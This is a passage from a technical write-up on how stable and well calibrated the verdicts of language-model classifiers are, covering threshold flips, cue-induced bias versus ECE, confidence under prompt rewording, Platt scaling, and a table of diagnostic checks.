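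Verdicts changed most often near the 0.5 threshold. GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changed for all 47 students whose median probability was within 0.05 of 0.5, but for only 51 of the 1,497 whose median was at least 0.20 away. Gemini gave no student a median probability within 0.05 of 0.5. Its verdicts may therefore be more stable partly because its probabilities are rarely near 0.5, and not only because they have less random variation.

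Having a person review every student within 0.10 of the threshold would cover 7.8% of students and catch 31% of GPT-5.4-mini's unstable verdicts. Widening the band to 0.20 would catch 90% of the unstable verdicts but require reviewing a third of all students.

Correcting Gemini's probabilities could make its verdicts less stable. Applying the second-years' intercept and slope while keeping the threshold at 0.5 would move the cut-off on the original scale to 0.76. Gemini's very low verdict-flip rate was measured at a cut-off of 0.5, so it would no longer apply. Its verdicts might flip more often at the new cut-off if it often gives probabilities around 0.75.

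### Calibration and bias in typed decision models

Lukassen and colleagues tested whether better-calibrated models are also better at resisting irrelevant cues, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer. They compared the eight typed decision models' calibration on unaltered prompts with their excess flip rates. The table orders the models from best to worst ECE on general user requests. The last column averages twelve tests on both general requests and science or maths questions, including the nonsense test, which counts failures to flip.

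| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Verdicts changed on repetition | Average excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 78% | 75% | 0.066 | 0.2% | 11.7 |
| Perplexity Decider | 82% | 75% | 0.073 | 0.0% | 11.2 |
| Jev | 83% | 78% | 0.081 | 1.8% | 10.9 |
| Tev1 | 74% | 66% | 0.089 | 0.0% | 11.7 |
| Kev | 71% | 65% | 0.099 | 0.0% | 13.4 |
| Clef | 93% | 75% | 0.184 | 0.0% | 11.8 |
| Clef Flash | 86% | 65% | 0.206 | 0.0% | 10.6 |
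| Solar Decide | 90% | 67% | 0.250 | 9.5% | 7.8 |

Models with lower ECE did not tend to have less bias. The rank correlations of ECE and the Brier score with the average excess were between −0.36 and 0.40, and their sign differed between the two sets of questions. With only eight models, though, a correlation has a standard error of almost 0.4, so these results cannot rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

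Clef is a real example of the stable but overconfident model. It gave the same verdict on every repeated request, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 18 points. On the science and maths questions, however, its average confidence of 97% was close to its accuracy of 99%. Kev's confidence was closer to its accuracy on general requests, where it was overconfident by six points, than on science and maths, where it was underconfident by 20 points.

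Solar Decide had the worst calibration and the lowest average excess. This doesn't show that poor calibration protects against bias, because the model's frequent random flips can hide the effect of a cue and make the estimates less precise. Lukassen and colleagues found a clear bias in only three of Solar Decide's twelve tests, but seven others were inconclusive. Without Solar Decide, the rank correlation between the ECE and excess figures in the table goes from about −0.3 to about 0.

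A calibration figure describes only the prompts it was measured on. Lukassen and colleagues measured ECE before adding any cues, so it does not describe the altered prompts. In the emotional-tone test, Jev chose the better answer only 27% of the time once that answer had been rewritten in the new tone. With two answers to choose from, its confidence in its choice cannot be below 50%, so it must have been overconfident by at least 23 points on those prompts. That minimum would be lower if some of the rewrites really did make the better answer worse. On the original science and maths questions, Jev had been slightly underconfident.

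Models also differ in how likely they are to flip a verdict at the same stated confidence. In a regression that accounted for the cue, the question and the stated confidence, Clef's odds of flipping were 2.2 times Jev's, while Tev1's were about half of Jev's. Clef's overconfidence may explain part of this, because an overconfident model states 0.9 on weaker evidence. But Clef Flash was even more overconfident, and its odds of flipping were slightly lower than Jev's. A review threshold chosen for one model therefore may not work for another.

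Asking in both orders and averaging the results removes flips caused by the order of the answers. If a model adds h to the log-odds of whichever answer comes second, averaging the log-odds over the two orders cancels h. Multiplying the log-odds by a positive constant doesn't remove these flips, because it leaves both verdicts unchanged. Lukassen and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead, which also gives the same result whichever answer comes first. This took twice as many queries and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, and only Tev1's improvement was statistically clear.

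The French typo test shows a similar mismatch between ECE and flips. On the original questions, ECE was 4.7% for Qwen3-8B and 16.4% for Gemma-3-27B, yet the heavier edits flipped about the same share of their answers (5.9% and 5.4%). ECE can even improve while accuracy and Brier score get worse. With the heavier edits, Qwen3-14B's ECE fell from 6.5% to 6.0%, but its accuracy dropped from 78.4% to 77.1% and its Brier score rose from 0.314 to 0.323.

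### Confidence under rewording

The typed decision models were tested on whether their verdicts changed. Xia and colleagues instead examined how far confidence in an answer moves when only the prompt changes. They tested nine language models from 2024 and early 2025 on factual questions, using five methods of obtaining confidence:

- the probability of the answer's tokens
- the same probability after Platt scaling
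- a written confidence
- the token probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer
- a separate classifier trained to predict whether answers are correct

They reworded the prompt that asked for the answer or, for written confidence, the prompt that asked for the confidence. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence across prompts. They also measured whether confidence changed more between different answers than between equivalent ones.

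No method did well on everything. The probability of "True" was the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but it changed considerably when the prompt was reworded. The trained classifier had the best Brier score and was robust to rewording, but it responded less to a change of answer than a baseline of random numbers did. Written confidence was the least robust. Across methods and models, better Brier scores correlated moderately with robustness, while stability across equivalent answers tended to accompany low sensitivity to different ones.

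GPT-4o's written confidence in one answer to a question about a children's television series ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 across seven prompts. Some of the prompts asked for a phrase such as "almost certain", which the researchers converted to a number, so part of the range may come from the change of scale.

Mistral's model failed in the opposite way. When asked who won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*, it wrongly named Nicole Scherzinger, with a written confidence between 0.80 and 1.00 for every prompt. Its confidence was also insensitive to the answer. When asked for the genre of *Amen*, a situation comedy, it gave every answer in the example, including drama, rap and reggae, a confidence of at least 0.85.

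The *Dancing with the Stars* answer also shows how the intercept in Platt scaling can introduce an error. The answer was wrong, and its token probability was appropriately low, between 0.01 and 0.13 across the prompts. Platt scaling raised it to between 0.62 and 0.69. At a threshold of 0.5, this changed the decision from "reject" to "accept" for every wording, so there was no flip between wordings before or after scaling. The range also shrank from 0.12 to 0.07, so the confidence looked steadier even though it was now too high for a wrong answer.

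This helps explain why Platt scaling scored well on robustness and poorly on sensitivity. Both scores measure differences in probability, and compressing the scale reduces both wanted and unwanted differences. To check whether a correction has made decisions more stable, an analyst should count verdict flips at the threshold in use.

### From a pattern to the next check

The same pattern can have several causes, so the table lists a likely cause for each pattern and a test that could confirm it or rule it out.

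| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Slope near 1, no overconfidence, many flips after rewording | Each wording leads the model to different evidence | Average the forecasts and refit the slope; a value above 1 supports this explanation |
| Slope below 1, many flips on repetition | Random error in the stated probabilities | Average more runs; the slope should rise toward 1 but not pass it |
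| Slope below 1, overconfidence, few flips | An inflated scale, or errors repeated on every run | Correct the scale, then add evidence that should reverse the verdict |
| No overconfidence, slope below 1 | Errors at different confidence levels cancel out | Compare confidence with accuracy at each level |
| No overconfidence, no flips, slope cannot be estimated | The same probability for every claim | Calculate the AUROC and change the evidence |
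| Slope near 1, intercept well below 0 | The probability of the event is too high throughout | Fit the intercept on local data, then measure flips at the new cut-off |
| Low ECE, many flips caused by irrelevant cues | Calibration measured only on inputs without the cues | Measure calibration on the altered inputs as well |
| Low excess flip rate, high repeat flip rate | Random flips hide the effect of the change | Repeat both versions and compare majority verdicts or average probabilities |
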